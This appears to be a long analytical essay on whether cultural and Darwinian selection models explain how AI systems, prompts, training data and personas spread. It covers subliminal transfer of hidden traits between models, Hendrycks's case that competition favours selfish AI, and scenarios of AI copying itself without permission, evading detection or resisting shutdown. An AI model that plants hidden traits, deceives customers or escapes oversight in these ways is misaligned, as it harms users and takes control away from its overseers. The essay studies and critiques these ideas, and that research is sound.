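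Experimenters can separate the effects of people's choices from those of memory by removing one of them. In a study by MacCallum and colleagues, members of the public chose among computer-generated tunes, so their memories could not distort the music. In a study by Ravignani and Delgado, people passed on musical material without choosing what to pass on. In both experiments, the music moved towards features that recur in human traditions.

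Nettle suspects that transmission shapes culture more than selection does. The evidence comes mainly from chain experiments, in which one participant hears a story, for example, and retells it, the next hears only the retelling, and so on. Every version has exactly one descendant, so there can be no selection. Yet after a few steps the material often bears little resemblance to the original. The changes also go in consistent directions, and artificial languages acquire regular grammar that nobody intended. These experiments show that transmission can produce orderly results by itself, but they cannot measure how strong selection is outside the laboratory, because their design excludes it.

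### Can anyone count cultural descendants?

Some researchers question whether cultural traits can be identified and traced from one person to the next, as we have assumed so far. Lewontin, whose three conditions allowed for cultural inheritance, later opposed the idea of cultural evolution. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Value of W, or, Interdisciplinary Engagements on Culture*, he and the historian Joseph Fracchia questioned in 1999 whether "the idea of monotheism", for example, could be treated as a cultural unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* finds few signs of consensus about what evolves. Sperber and Claidière (2008), in *Defining and explaining culture*, argue that no boundary separates cultural information from individual information, because they differ only in degree.

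Selection models can do without discrete units, though. Song entropy varies continuously, and the Price equation applies to it as easily as to two types of chatbot. It may not even matter what we count. Claidière and colleagues describe a folktale that each person who remembers it tells to six listeners, and that a listener must hear five times before remembering it. Each remembered version therefore produces six hearings, and each hearing produces a fifth of a remembered version. Whether we count hearings or memories, the number grows by a factor of 1.2 per round. But a listener's memory combines several tellings, and the next telling adds new material, so we can learn from either count that the tale is spreading, but not how its plot is changing.

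Another objection is that people copy too badly for selection to accumulate anything. Suppose there are two possible words, everyone in a population starts with the same one, and each learner mishears one word in ten as the other. If learners copy one person each, only about 55% will use the original word after ten generations. Richerson and Boyd, among others, reply that people can learn from several people and so cancel out individual mistakes, as Claidière and colleagues report. In this example, if each learner listens to five people and adopts the word they seem to use most, the original word stays at about 99%, even though everyone still mishears just as often.

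People who learn from many others may blend what they hear, which soon removes the differences that selection acts on. If each singer adopts the average entropy of five randomly chosen teachers, the variance in the population falls to a fifth of its original value after one generation and a twenty-fifth after two. Poor copying helps by adding new variation. If learners' mistakes and embellishments add a variance of 1 in each generation, the population's variance settles at 1.25 instead of disappearing.

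The objection that people influence each other in both directions is harder to answer. Nettle imagines that A suggests a theory to B, who drafts a paper. A reads the draft and sees that the theory needs revision, and B then changes how she presents it. Each has influenced the other, so neither is the ancestor. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, similarly argues that culture depends less on imitation than on argument, communication and deciding whom to trust, none of which need have faithful copying as its function. An idea that attracts many people at first may lose them once they discuss it. Nettle's example is populist policies, whose cultural fitness would depend on whether we measured it before or after the discussion.

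Modellers can restore a clear direction of influence by counting performances instead of people, since a later performance cannot influence an earlier one. This works if each performance draws on a few others, but ancestry explains very little about a performance that draws slightly on thousands of others, as well as on films and street noise. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* extends the equation to allow different degrees of influence and people who both influence and follow others, as on social media. This answers the mathematical part of the objection, but the paper acknowledges that the amount of influence will often be hard to measure.

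Critics also point out that people change their culture on purpose. Theorists of cultural evolution have never denied this, and they represent it as guided variation. However, Godfrey-Smith thinks selection explains less when variation is biased in this way. Nettle would reserve "Darwinian" for cases where selection is prominent, because Darwin's distinctive idea was that selection could produce good design without help from transmission.

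A model can also easily leave out power and institutions. A government can make every school teach the same language, whatever parents and children would have chosen. A modeller could record the government as a very successful ancestor with a million learners, and the Price equation would still hold, but the explanation for the language's spread would lie in how the government came to power and why it wanted that language. *Culture does evolve*, which replies to Fracchia and Lewontin, argues that explanations of particular events are compatible with general evolutionary ones. That may be right, but a model that takes the government's success as given could not have predicted the policy.

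### Cultural attraction

A student taking notes in a lecture will usually correct the lecturer's spelling mistakes. The correct spelling survives without accurate copying because the student already knows it. Claidière and colleagues call processes like this "constructive", in contrast to "preservative" ones such as learning by rote. If many people reconstruct what they learn in similar ways, their versions will converge on particular forms, which the authors call attractors.

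Children who learn the word "red", for example, hear it applied to many different shades. Their colour vision makes certain shades stand out, and they treat these as the most typical red, rather than the first shade they came across or the average of them all. Since vision is much the same in everyone, they settle on similar shades. Words such as "crimson" lack this support, so people disagree more about what they mean.

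The same paper uses a simplified model to show how attraction can change a population. In the model, English speakers borrow the Latin word "data" and at first nearly all pronounce it "dar-ta". The table gives how many later utterances of each pronunciation one utterance produces.

| One utterance of | Later utterances of "dar-ta" | Later utterances of "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
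| "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

The two pronunciations are equally good at producing more of themselves. But "day-ta" fits the sounds of English better, so people who hear "dar-ta" often say "day-ta", while the reverse is rare. If "day-ta" starts as one utterance in a thousand, its share rises to 44% after one step and eventually settles at 86%.

Counting descendants would predict the wrong winner here. If we include every utterance that a pronunciation leads to, "dar-ta" has 9 descendants and "day-ta" has 5.1, but "dar-ta" loses because so many of its descendants are "day-ta".

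If neither pronunciation ever produced the other, the one that produced more copies of itself would take over, as in an ordinary selection model. Claidière and colleagues therefore regard selection as a special case of attraction. Attraction can also produce good design. For example, people are very sensitive to direct eye contact, and where painters are free to choose, portraits tend over time to show people looking straight at the viewer. Genetic selection probably shaped our sensitivity to eyes, but it need not have acted on the paintings.

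Almost anything can count as a cause of attraction, including the environment, institutions and people's existing beliefs. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* points out that attraction, defined this way, covers every case of cultural change. Saying that a pronunciation spread because it was an attractor is then as uninformative as saying that the fittest survived because they were fit. Claidière and colleagues accept that attraction only describes what happened, and that particular causes, such as the sounds of English, have to explain it. They also acknowledge that nobody has a general statement of what attraction leads to, comparable to the claim that selection maximises fitness.

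### Chains of learners with the same expectations

Under certain conditions, we can calculate exactly where a chain of learners will end up. We assume the learners are Bayesian, which means they start with a degree of belief in each possibility, called a prior, and revise it in proportion to how well that possibility predicts what they hear.

Suppose a language can form its plurals by a regular or an irregular rule. Speakers follow their own rule 90% of the time and use the other rule by mistake 10% of the time. Each learner hears one plural from one speaker, adopts a rule, and then produces a plural for the next learner. Before hearing anything, learners give the regular rule a probability of 80%.

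1. A learner who hears a regular plural becomes 97% confident in the regular rule, since 0.8 × 0.9 is 0.72, 0.2 × 0.1 is 0.02, and 0.72 is 97% of their sum.
2. A learner who hears an irregular plural becomes 69% confident in the irregular rule, by the same method.
3. Each learner then adopts a rule at random with these probabilities, so someone who is 69% confident in the irregular rule adopts it 69% of the time.

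If many such chains start with a speaker who uses the irregular rule, 37% of speakers use the regular rule after one step, 57% after two and 77% after five. In the long run the share is 80%, which equals the learners' prior, and it would be the same if every chain had started with the regular rule.

This is not a coincidence of the numbers. Let *h* be a speaker's rule, *d* what the learner hears and *h′* the rule the learner adopts. If the speakers' rules already match the prior, the probability that a learner adopts *h′* is:

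$$\sum_d\sum_h P(h)\,P(d\mid h)\,P(h'\mid d)=\sum_d P(d)\,P(h'\mid d)=P(h')$$

When the mix of rules among speakers matches the prior, the mix among learners does too, so the population stays at that mix. It reaches that mix from any starting point, as long as slips can lead learners of either rule's speakers to adopt the other rule. Hearing more examples makes each learner more likely to adopt the previous speaker's rule, which slows the change but doesn't alter each rule's final share.

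Every speaker has exactly one learner, so no rule can spread because its speakers have more learners. The outcome reflects what learners expected before they heard anything. Even if speakers who used the irregular rule had two learners each and the others still had one, about 60% of speakers would end up using the regular rule.

However, the result depends on how people turn beliefs into choices. If learners always adopt the more probable rule instead of choosing at random, the example above settles at 50%, because hearing one plural is enough to make either rule the more probable one. If their prior for the regular rule were 95%, one irregular plural would no longer persuade them, and everyone would end up using the regular rule. The exact match with the prior also requires that all learners have the same prior, know how often speakers make mistakes, and each learn from only one person.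 Real learners rarely meet all these conditions, so we should not infer people's expectations directly from their culture. The example still shows that a trait can become common without anyone preferring to copy those who have it.

### Choosing what to count

No single model will fit every kind of culture. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, considers this the real obstacle to a unified Darwinian theory, since some kinds resemble genetic inheritance much more closely than others. Children learn the sounds of their native language early, mostly without discussion, and may change them little afterwards, so it makes sense to speak of ancestors and descendants. Political opinions are less like genetic inheritance, because people revise them throughout their lives, often in argument with others who are revising theirs.

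The Price equation remains useful wherever we can trace who learned what from whom. But we can't start with genetic fitness, as biologists usually do. That works for genes because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are undirected, so a trait that keeps spreading has usually helped its bearers leave more offspring. A learned trait can spread without this advantage, as the small-family norm did even though its holders had half as many children as everyone else.

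With AI, it would be just as risky to assume that the number of copies in use is what matters. Suppose a company withdraws a coding assistant that hardly anyone bought, but three rivals adopt its method of testing each program before showing it to the user. The method may end up in millions of products even though no copies of the assistant are still running. Sales figures would be the right measure for forecasting the company's future, but forecasting how AI systems will write programs would require knowing which developers had adopted the method and how they had changed it.

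## What is copied when AI develops

As AI develops, developers and users copy at least six kinds of thing, including methods like the coding assistant's, and each kind has its own measure of success. In the table below, an agent framework is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. A prompt is the text a model receives as instructions, and a persona is a recognisable character that a chatbot adopts.

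| Unit | What counts as a copy | How faithful | Parents | Realised fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A duplicate file, or a model trained further from it | Exact, until someone trains it further | Usually one | Downloads, derived models, computing power spent on running it |
| Training data and model outputs | Text that trains another model | Exact for the text, partial for the traits behind it | Often many | Models trained on it |
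| Code and agent frameworks | A program or fragment reused in another project | Exact, until someone edits it | Often many | Projects that depend on it |
| Prompts and personas | A pasted or rewritten text, or a character that reappears elsewhere | Anything from exact to loose | One or several | Agents or conversations that use it |
| Research methods | Another team's use of the method | The idea survives, but the settings vary | Several | Models built with it, citations |
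| Firms | A spin-off, or a rival that imitates the firm | Loose | Several | Growth in revenue, spin-offs |

### Family trees of model weights

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models and usually record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to reconstruct family trees among 1.86 million models. A child may be a fine-tuned version of its parent, or a quantised one, which stores each weight less precisely so it runs on cheaper hardware. It may also be an adapter, a small file of changes to the parent's weights. A few children are merges, which combine the weights of two or more parents.

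Most models derived from another model have no derivatives of their own. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct derivatives, and only two of them, both fine-tuned versions, had further models derived from them. The whole family tree contained 147 models over five generations.

Which model is fittest also depends on how fitness is measured. The most downloaded model on the site was a detector of explicit images, but the one with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images. Someone forecasting what people will run next year might start from downloads, but should start from the number of children when forecasting what developers will build on.

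To see how traits pass from parent to child, Laufer and colleagues compared the labels in the models' metadata, such as licence, language and task. Models from the same family had more similar labels than random pairs did. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, whereas random copying errors would make them resemble each other less. If each child randomly changed 10% of its parent's labels, it would share 90% with its parent and only about 81% with a sibling. Siblings can be more alike than that only if developers tend to make the same changes independently.

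The changes had consistent directions. Licences differed between parent and child in about 15% of cases, and 84% of those changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Compared with their parents, children listed fewer languages, more often listed only English, and had documentation about half as long.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that models are responding to pressures from their environment, such as a large market for English-language products. That may be right, but a change between parent and child belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, not the selection term. Showing selection would require evidence such as English-only models leaving more descendants than their multilingual siblings. A new label is also weak evidence of a new trait. If a developer fine-tunes a multilingual model and lists only English, the model may still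 handle French as well as before.

### Traits that pass through training data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. The student naturally picks up habits that the text displays. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that it can also pick up traits with no visible connection to the text, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

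1. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student's answer depends heavily on how step 3 is done. Researchers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter. The adapter's "rank" limits how many independent changes it can make. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. The student answered "cat" 87% of the time when trained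 with a rank-1 adapter, but only 3% of the time with full fine-tuning.

Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, and concluded that LoRA caused the whole effect. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for every rank, the peak disappeared and transfer weakened as the rank rose. They also got transfer with full fine-tuning by using far more data. LoRA therefore strengthens subliminal learning but isn't necessary for it.

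A more important question for a selection model is whether the teacher and student must share a base model, the pretrained model both start from. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, and offered a mathematical reason. If teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to match the teacher's numbers also moves its weights toward the teacher's, which can change its answers about animals. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen families of models. An OLMo student named cats 1.7% of the time after training on numbers from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, compared with 1.5% before.

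However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models. They trained thousands of students and counted those whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student. The table gives some results for Pythia, a family of small research models, and its last row pairs Pythia with OLMo.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
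|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is much weaker without one. Even these figures may overstate transfer between different models, because the strongest cases in Pythia often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Transfer was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token (a word or part of one). With this method, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But a developer who has only the teacher's text can't use it.

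Copying is imprecise even when it works. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a standard opening instruction that named the model as Qwen. The student then mentioned wolves, its teacher's favourite animal, in 50% of answers when the instruction was present and 13% when it was absent. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may acquire a trait related to its teacher's. For example, a teacher's preference for one colour may strengthen the student's preference for another.

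Abilities can also pass partially from one model to another. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to unrelated instructions. After training on those answers, a student with the same base model improved on its original 26.6% but remained far less accurate than the teacher. A student from another model family did not improve.

A dataset may train many models but pass on its hidden traits mainly to those that share the teacher's base model. A modeller who treats data as the unit that is copied therefore still has to record which weights each student started from.

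### Code and what travels with it

Programmers can copy code exactly, and one program may combine parts of dozens of others. The success of a piece of code then depends on how many projects use it, whichever models they run. For example, an agent framework could spread through a thousand companies even if each used a different model.

Popular code can also spread things that nobody chose. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the documentation of about 30% of derived models contained the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". They attribute this to the software that people use to fine-tune models and make adapters, which writes the documentation automatically. The phrase became common because the software was useful, just as a neutral gene can spread because it is located near a beneficial one. An agent framework's default prompt could become common for the same reason,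 even if a different prompt would work better.

### Prompts in chains, games and markets

Prompts and other texts are easier to study than weights, because researchers can read every version. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of 50 steps. At each step, a model rewrote the previous version. As in the chain experiments with people, there was no selection.

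They measured how strongly the chains pulled different texts towards the same value of a property such as length. For each property they fitted a straight line that predicted the final value from the initial one:

$$\text{final}=I+s\times\text{initial}$$

If *s* lies between 0 and 1, repeated chains converge on *I*/(1 − *s*), and the pull towards that value has strength 1 − *s*. For example, if *I* is 400 characters and *s* is 0.5, a text of 2,000 characters shrinks to 1,400 after one chain and 1,100 after two, approaching 800. The pull was stronger when models continued a text than when they rephrased it, and stronger for toxicity, which fell almost to zero, than for length. Results after one step also did not reliably predict results after many. When the models were told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's versions were less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but more toxic after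 nine steps.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, added selection. Twelve agents played a game in which one could give resources to another, who received double the amount. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors', so each new agent could have six parents. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those that ran on GPT-4o. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how current ones would behave, but it shows that the same copying rules can have opposite effects in models with different weights.

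The experiment couldn't separate the effect of selection from a tendency of new agents to write more, or less, cooperative strategies than the ones they had read. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, addressed this by adding a population without selection. Each population contained 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts.

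Agents earned 100 units for any answer. One market fined them 500 units for each wrong answer, while the other charged one unit per token. When an agent went bankrupt, the model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents, and the new version replaced the bankrupt agent's prompt. In the neutral population, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. They ran each version ten times, with these average results:

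| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though nobody penalised correct answers. This happened because agents that wrote out their working made fewer mistakes but paid more. Successful prompts came to contain phrases such as "Silence is mandatory". The agents couldn't have planned this, since they never learned the payment rules or their own results.

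Accuracy also rose in the neutral population, although with only ten runs this could have been chance. Rewriting alone may therefore have favoured careful prompts, and part of the other market's rise from 37% to 94% may be due to transmission. Selection probably did contribute, because accuracy, though not token use, ended significantly higher than in the neutral population. Chance also removed two thirds of the founding lineages from the neutral population, so the loss of most lineages is not in itself a sign of selection.

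Every agent in these populations ran on the same model throughout, so a modeller who counted weights would have recorded no evolution in any of them.

### Personas said to spread through their users

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, while investigating reports of psychosis among chatbot users. She found people posting on behalf of AI personas, which she called Spiral Personas. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, these personas claimed to be sentient and wrote about recursion and "The Spiral" in quasi-religious terms.

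The posts have been observed, but the claim that the personas use people to reproduce is a conjecture. *Persona Parasitology* describes them as spreading between users and models through "seeds", "spores" and manipulation of users' behaviour. On this account, a user posts text that brings out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and that person then posts more.

Similar personas could also appear without copying. Millions of people use the same few models, and long conversations about consciousness may lead a model to the same themes each time, much as Perez and colleagues' chains converged from different starting texts. Lopez looked for accounts that fitted a pattern, so her collection can't be used to estimate how often such personas arise in users who have never seen the posts. Researchers could test this by adding the posted texts to some new conversations and ordinary texts of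 similar length to others, then comparing how often the persona appears. Only the additional cases in the conversations with the posted texts would count towards those texts' realised fitness.

A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* proposed that users see the personas as fellow sentient beings in need of help, so the users' behaviour is misguided altruism rather than the result of parasitism. This is a reasonable objection to the word "parasite", which implies harm to a host, but the altruism explanation is compatible with selection. If people repost texts out of compassion, texts that arouse more compassion will leave more copies, whether or not the persona has any aims of its own.

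### Research methods and firms

LoRA is an example of a research method that spread. The teams led by Cloud, Nief, Feng and Tang all used it, and none needed a copy of another team's model to do so. They copied the idea but not all the settings, and different learning rates help explain why Nief and Feng disagreed.

The number of models that developers train with a method is a better measure of its use than the number of citations, though companies often don't disclose how they train their models. Citations are easy to count, but they can mislead as a measure of a method's success. For example, Feng and colleagues cite Nief and colleagues partly to correct them, and a citation count would include this as a success for the claim that Feng and colleagues reject.

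Firms fit a selection model less easily. They go bankrupt, as Pilgrim and colleagues' agents did, but a successful firm usually grows instead of producing new firms. A modeller can treat each dollar of revenue as a member of the population, so that when a firm's revenue doubles, each dollar counts as having left two copies. This would forecast market shares, but not which of the firm's traits will last. The firm may replace every model it sells within a year, while departing staff may take its methods to several competitors.

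### A retired model with many successors

Suppose a company runs equal numbers of copies of two chatbots, A and B. A writes better answers but costs more to run, so the company retires it and deletes its weights. But the company has already saved millions of A's answers, and developers use them to train 40 new models, compared with only 5 trained on B's answers.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
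| Share of running copies after A's retirement | 0% | 100% |
| Models trained on its answers | 40 | 5 |
| The same, weighted by share of training data | 4 | 2.5 |

A has failed if we count copies of its weights, but succeeded if we count the models trained on its answers. The last row shows the result if A's answers make up 10% of the training data for each of its 40 successors, and B's make up 50% for each of its 5. A's lead is then much smaller, because its answers are a smaller share of each successor's training data.

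Even the weighted count does not determine which of A's traits will survive. Suppose A numbers the steps in its answers and also slightly prefers one brand of software, though its saved answers never mention that brand. Any successor can learn to number its steps, because the numbers are in the text. The preference would pass mainly to successors built on the same base model as A, if subliminal learning works for brands as it does for animals. If 10 of the 40 successors share that base, the preference may reach at most those 10.

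The preference lasts only if those successors pass it on to enough other models. If all 10 acquire it, and each one's answers are used to train three more models, 40% of which also acquire it, the number of models with the preference grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation, from 10 to 12 to about 14. If only 30% acquire it, the factor is 0.9 and the preference dies out. If the preference turned out to be harmful, the company could not remove it by deleting A's weights. It would have to test the models trained on A's answers, starting with the 10 that share A's base model.

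## Who decides which AI systems are copied

The company that retired chatbot A decided how many copies of it would run, but other developers decided how many models would learn from its answers. To predict which traits will spread, a modeller has to specify who makes such choices and what they look for. Hendrycks thinks competition will determine which systems are copied, whatever individual developers want, and will produce selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs, and that breeders can select for obedience.

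### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, so natural selection applies to it.
2. Competition makes this selection strong, because companies and governments that hand more decisions to AI beat those that hold back.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

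Hendrycks imagines a company that at first checks its AI system's work carefully. After months without a correction, the checks look like a waste of money, and the company drops them. It gives the system broader tasks, such as planning a whole marketing campaign, and eventually access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Rivals that still supervise every step are slower and more expensive, so they lose business.

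He cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could inspect. In the 2010s, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules of the game. Language models later acquired abilities that their developers had not planned or predicted. Developers accepted less transparency in return for better performance, but this isn't evidence that the systems behaved selfishly.

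Hendrycks bases his argument on what would help a system spread. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second company's agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies may copy it. The size of this advantage depends on the law. An illegal shortcut that earns $100,000 but carries a 10% risk of a $500,000 fine gains the company $50,000 on average. If the fine is $1.5 million, the shortcut loses $50,000 on average. In that case, an agent that calculates correctly will obey the law and have no advantage over one that always does.

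Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever the system intends. Male lions that kill a rival's cubs are selfish in this sense, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. An AI system that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and counts any trait as selfish if it expands AI systems' influence at people's expense. It includes helping people build AI that is more intelligent but harder to interpret.

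Under such a broad definition, even a payroll program that replaces three clerks counts as selfish. The conclusion is then easy to reach but not very alarming. Systems that resist their owners would be alarming, but Hendrycks would have to show that people will keep copying them. A system could also spread because it cares about people. If patients recover faster with a medical assistant that puts their health first, hospitals may buy more copies of it.

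### More and less Darwinian processes

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. Their main criticism is that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He argues that it applies to AI by using the term for any process that meets the conditions, which includes deliberate animal breeding. But he then argues that it produces selfishness using examples from the wild, where no one chooses which animals reproduce.

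They describe the difference using "Darwinian spaces", an idea from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Each dimension of the space is one way a population can be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection. Empires are a marginal case because they grow at different rates but have no clear offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they multiply without varying. The table compares AI development with a textbook case.

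| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Largely deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| Causes of success | Mainly the individual's own traits | Also its maker's money and existing customers |
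| Choice of survivors | No one chooses | Developers, buyers and regulators choose |

A product's success can depend on something other than its own traits. According to Hendrycks, Microsoft required people to use Internet Explorer for certain websites and prevented them from removing it. Users eventually abandoned it because of its errors and security problems, and Microsoft's current browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

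Boudry and Friederich consider the choice of survivors the most important dimension. Even if variation were random, people who chose among the variants could steer the population towards traits they wanted. A process's position in a Darwinian space gives us a reason to distrust analogies with wild animals, but to predict which traits will spread, we also need to know what the people choosing want.

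### Domestication and going feral

Boudry and Friederich propose domestication as a better analogy. *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”* explains that by the second half of the nineteenth century, the usual test of domestication was whether people controlled an organism's reproduction. House cats only partly meet this test, because most choose their own mates. AI systems meet it more clearly, since developers decide which models to train, release and withdraw.

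Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because owners killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Competition among these dogs to reproduce was fierce, but it favoured docility. Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication does not guarantee safety. Some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

Aviation is one example used to argue that a competitive market can also make a technology safer. Passengers care about safety, so airlines compete on it, and accidents can ruin a company's reputation. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over several decades, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

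These cases may be a poor guide to AI, as Boudry and Friederich partly acknowledge. Engineers understand how reactors fail and can design rules for each type of failure, but a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in many unrelated ways. Developers also understand little about how their models work internally. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. But working this way is risky. In their own example, breeding has sometimes reactivated a dormant gene and made potatoes poisonous.

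Airline passengers have a strong reason to choose a safe airline because they could die in a crash, but the buyer of an AI system may suffer nothing when it harms someone else. A company might buy an agent that wins contracts by deceiving its customers, unless the law makes the company pay for the damage. Whether competition favours safe AI therefore depends partly on who bears the losses that AI systems cause.

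Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied and competed for computing power, selection could favour systems that resisted attempts to switch them off. Similarly, domestic animals "go feral" when they escape and breed on their own.

### Selection without a breeder

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI development could be heading in this direction. Their paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* is about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. The abstract, reproduced in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from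 an open environment and human control erodes.

One example of the ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Small programs copied themselves in a computer's memory, sometimes with errors, and competed for memory and processing time. Ray set no task for them. The only pressure was to replicate quickly, as *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains, and this favoured shorter programs because they took less time to copy. If copying time is proportional to length, a 60-instruction program makes four copies in the time an 80-instruction program takes to make three.

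The programs were too simple to intend anything, but some then evolved to exploit others by running the others' copying instructions instead of their own. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* calls these programs parasites, and reports that hyper-parasites and defences against parasites followed.

Tierra is good evidence that exploitation can emerge when nobody selects for it, but much weaker evidence about whether AI systems will ever exist under such conditions, because Ray's programs could copy themselves from the start and he provided an environment in which their errors could accumulate. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that current experiments in open-ended self-improvement mostly remain under human supervision, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. They also consider catastrophe less likely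 in a breeder scenario.

The two scenarios leave out cases in which people have only partial control. People may choose which variants to favour without controlling reproduction, or control reproduction without choosing every trait that spreads:

| | People control reproduction | People do not control reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| People try to choose which variants survive | A breeder mates only the tamest dogs | Doctors use an antibiotic, and resistant bacteria multiply |
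| No one tries to choose | Animals that happen to cope well with captivity leave more young | Programs compete for memory in Tierra |

The captive animals are an example of what Darwin called "unconscious" selection. *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals* describes this as selection on traits that evolve unintentionally when people breed animals in unnatural surroundings. People who fully control which animals reproduce may therefore still not control the traits that result.

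A different danger resembles antibiotic resistance. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports a warning that imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for the ability to escape it. Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading without permission, and one in a thousand is harder to detect. A clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the harder-to-detect ones, whose share rises from 0.1% to 4.8%. A second, equally effective clean-up raises it to 71% if nothing reproduces in between.

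However, the two clean-ups also reduce the population from a million to about 350. The danger depends on whether the survivors can multiply again before the next clean-up. If a developer rejects a model and keeps control of its weights, the model can't multiply.

### Is AI like a domestic animal?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry find the analogy with domestication too reassuring. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their objections and answers them.

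One objection is that AI has no single breeder. When developers publish a model's weights, hobbyists, competitors and other users can copy and modify them for their own purposes. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry replies that domestication usually worked this way, with thousands of people making their own decisions about crops and animals. Dogs became more varied because people wanted different things from them, and he expects the same of AI.

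This is partly a dispute about words, since both sides agree that many people are choosing and nobody controls the whole population. Boudry also predicts variety, but that prediction applies only to traits people disagree about. Dog owners wanted different sizes and coats, but hardly any wanted a dog that would bite them. Preferences that nearly everyone shares can move a whole population in one direction without coordination.

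Another objection is that selection happens at several stages. A developer may choose a docile model, but a social media platform may then favour versions that keep people scrolling, and criminals may favour versions suited to attacks. Boudry accepts this but attributes the harm to human intentions, as with cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He thinks calling such products selfish is misleading, just as it would be to say that a poodle's genes manipulate people into breeding fluffy dogs.

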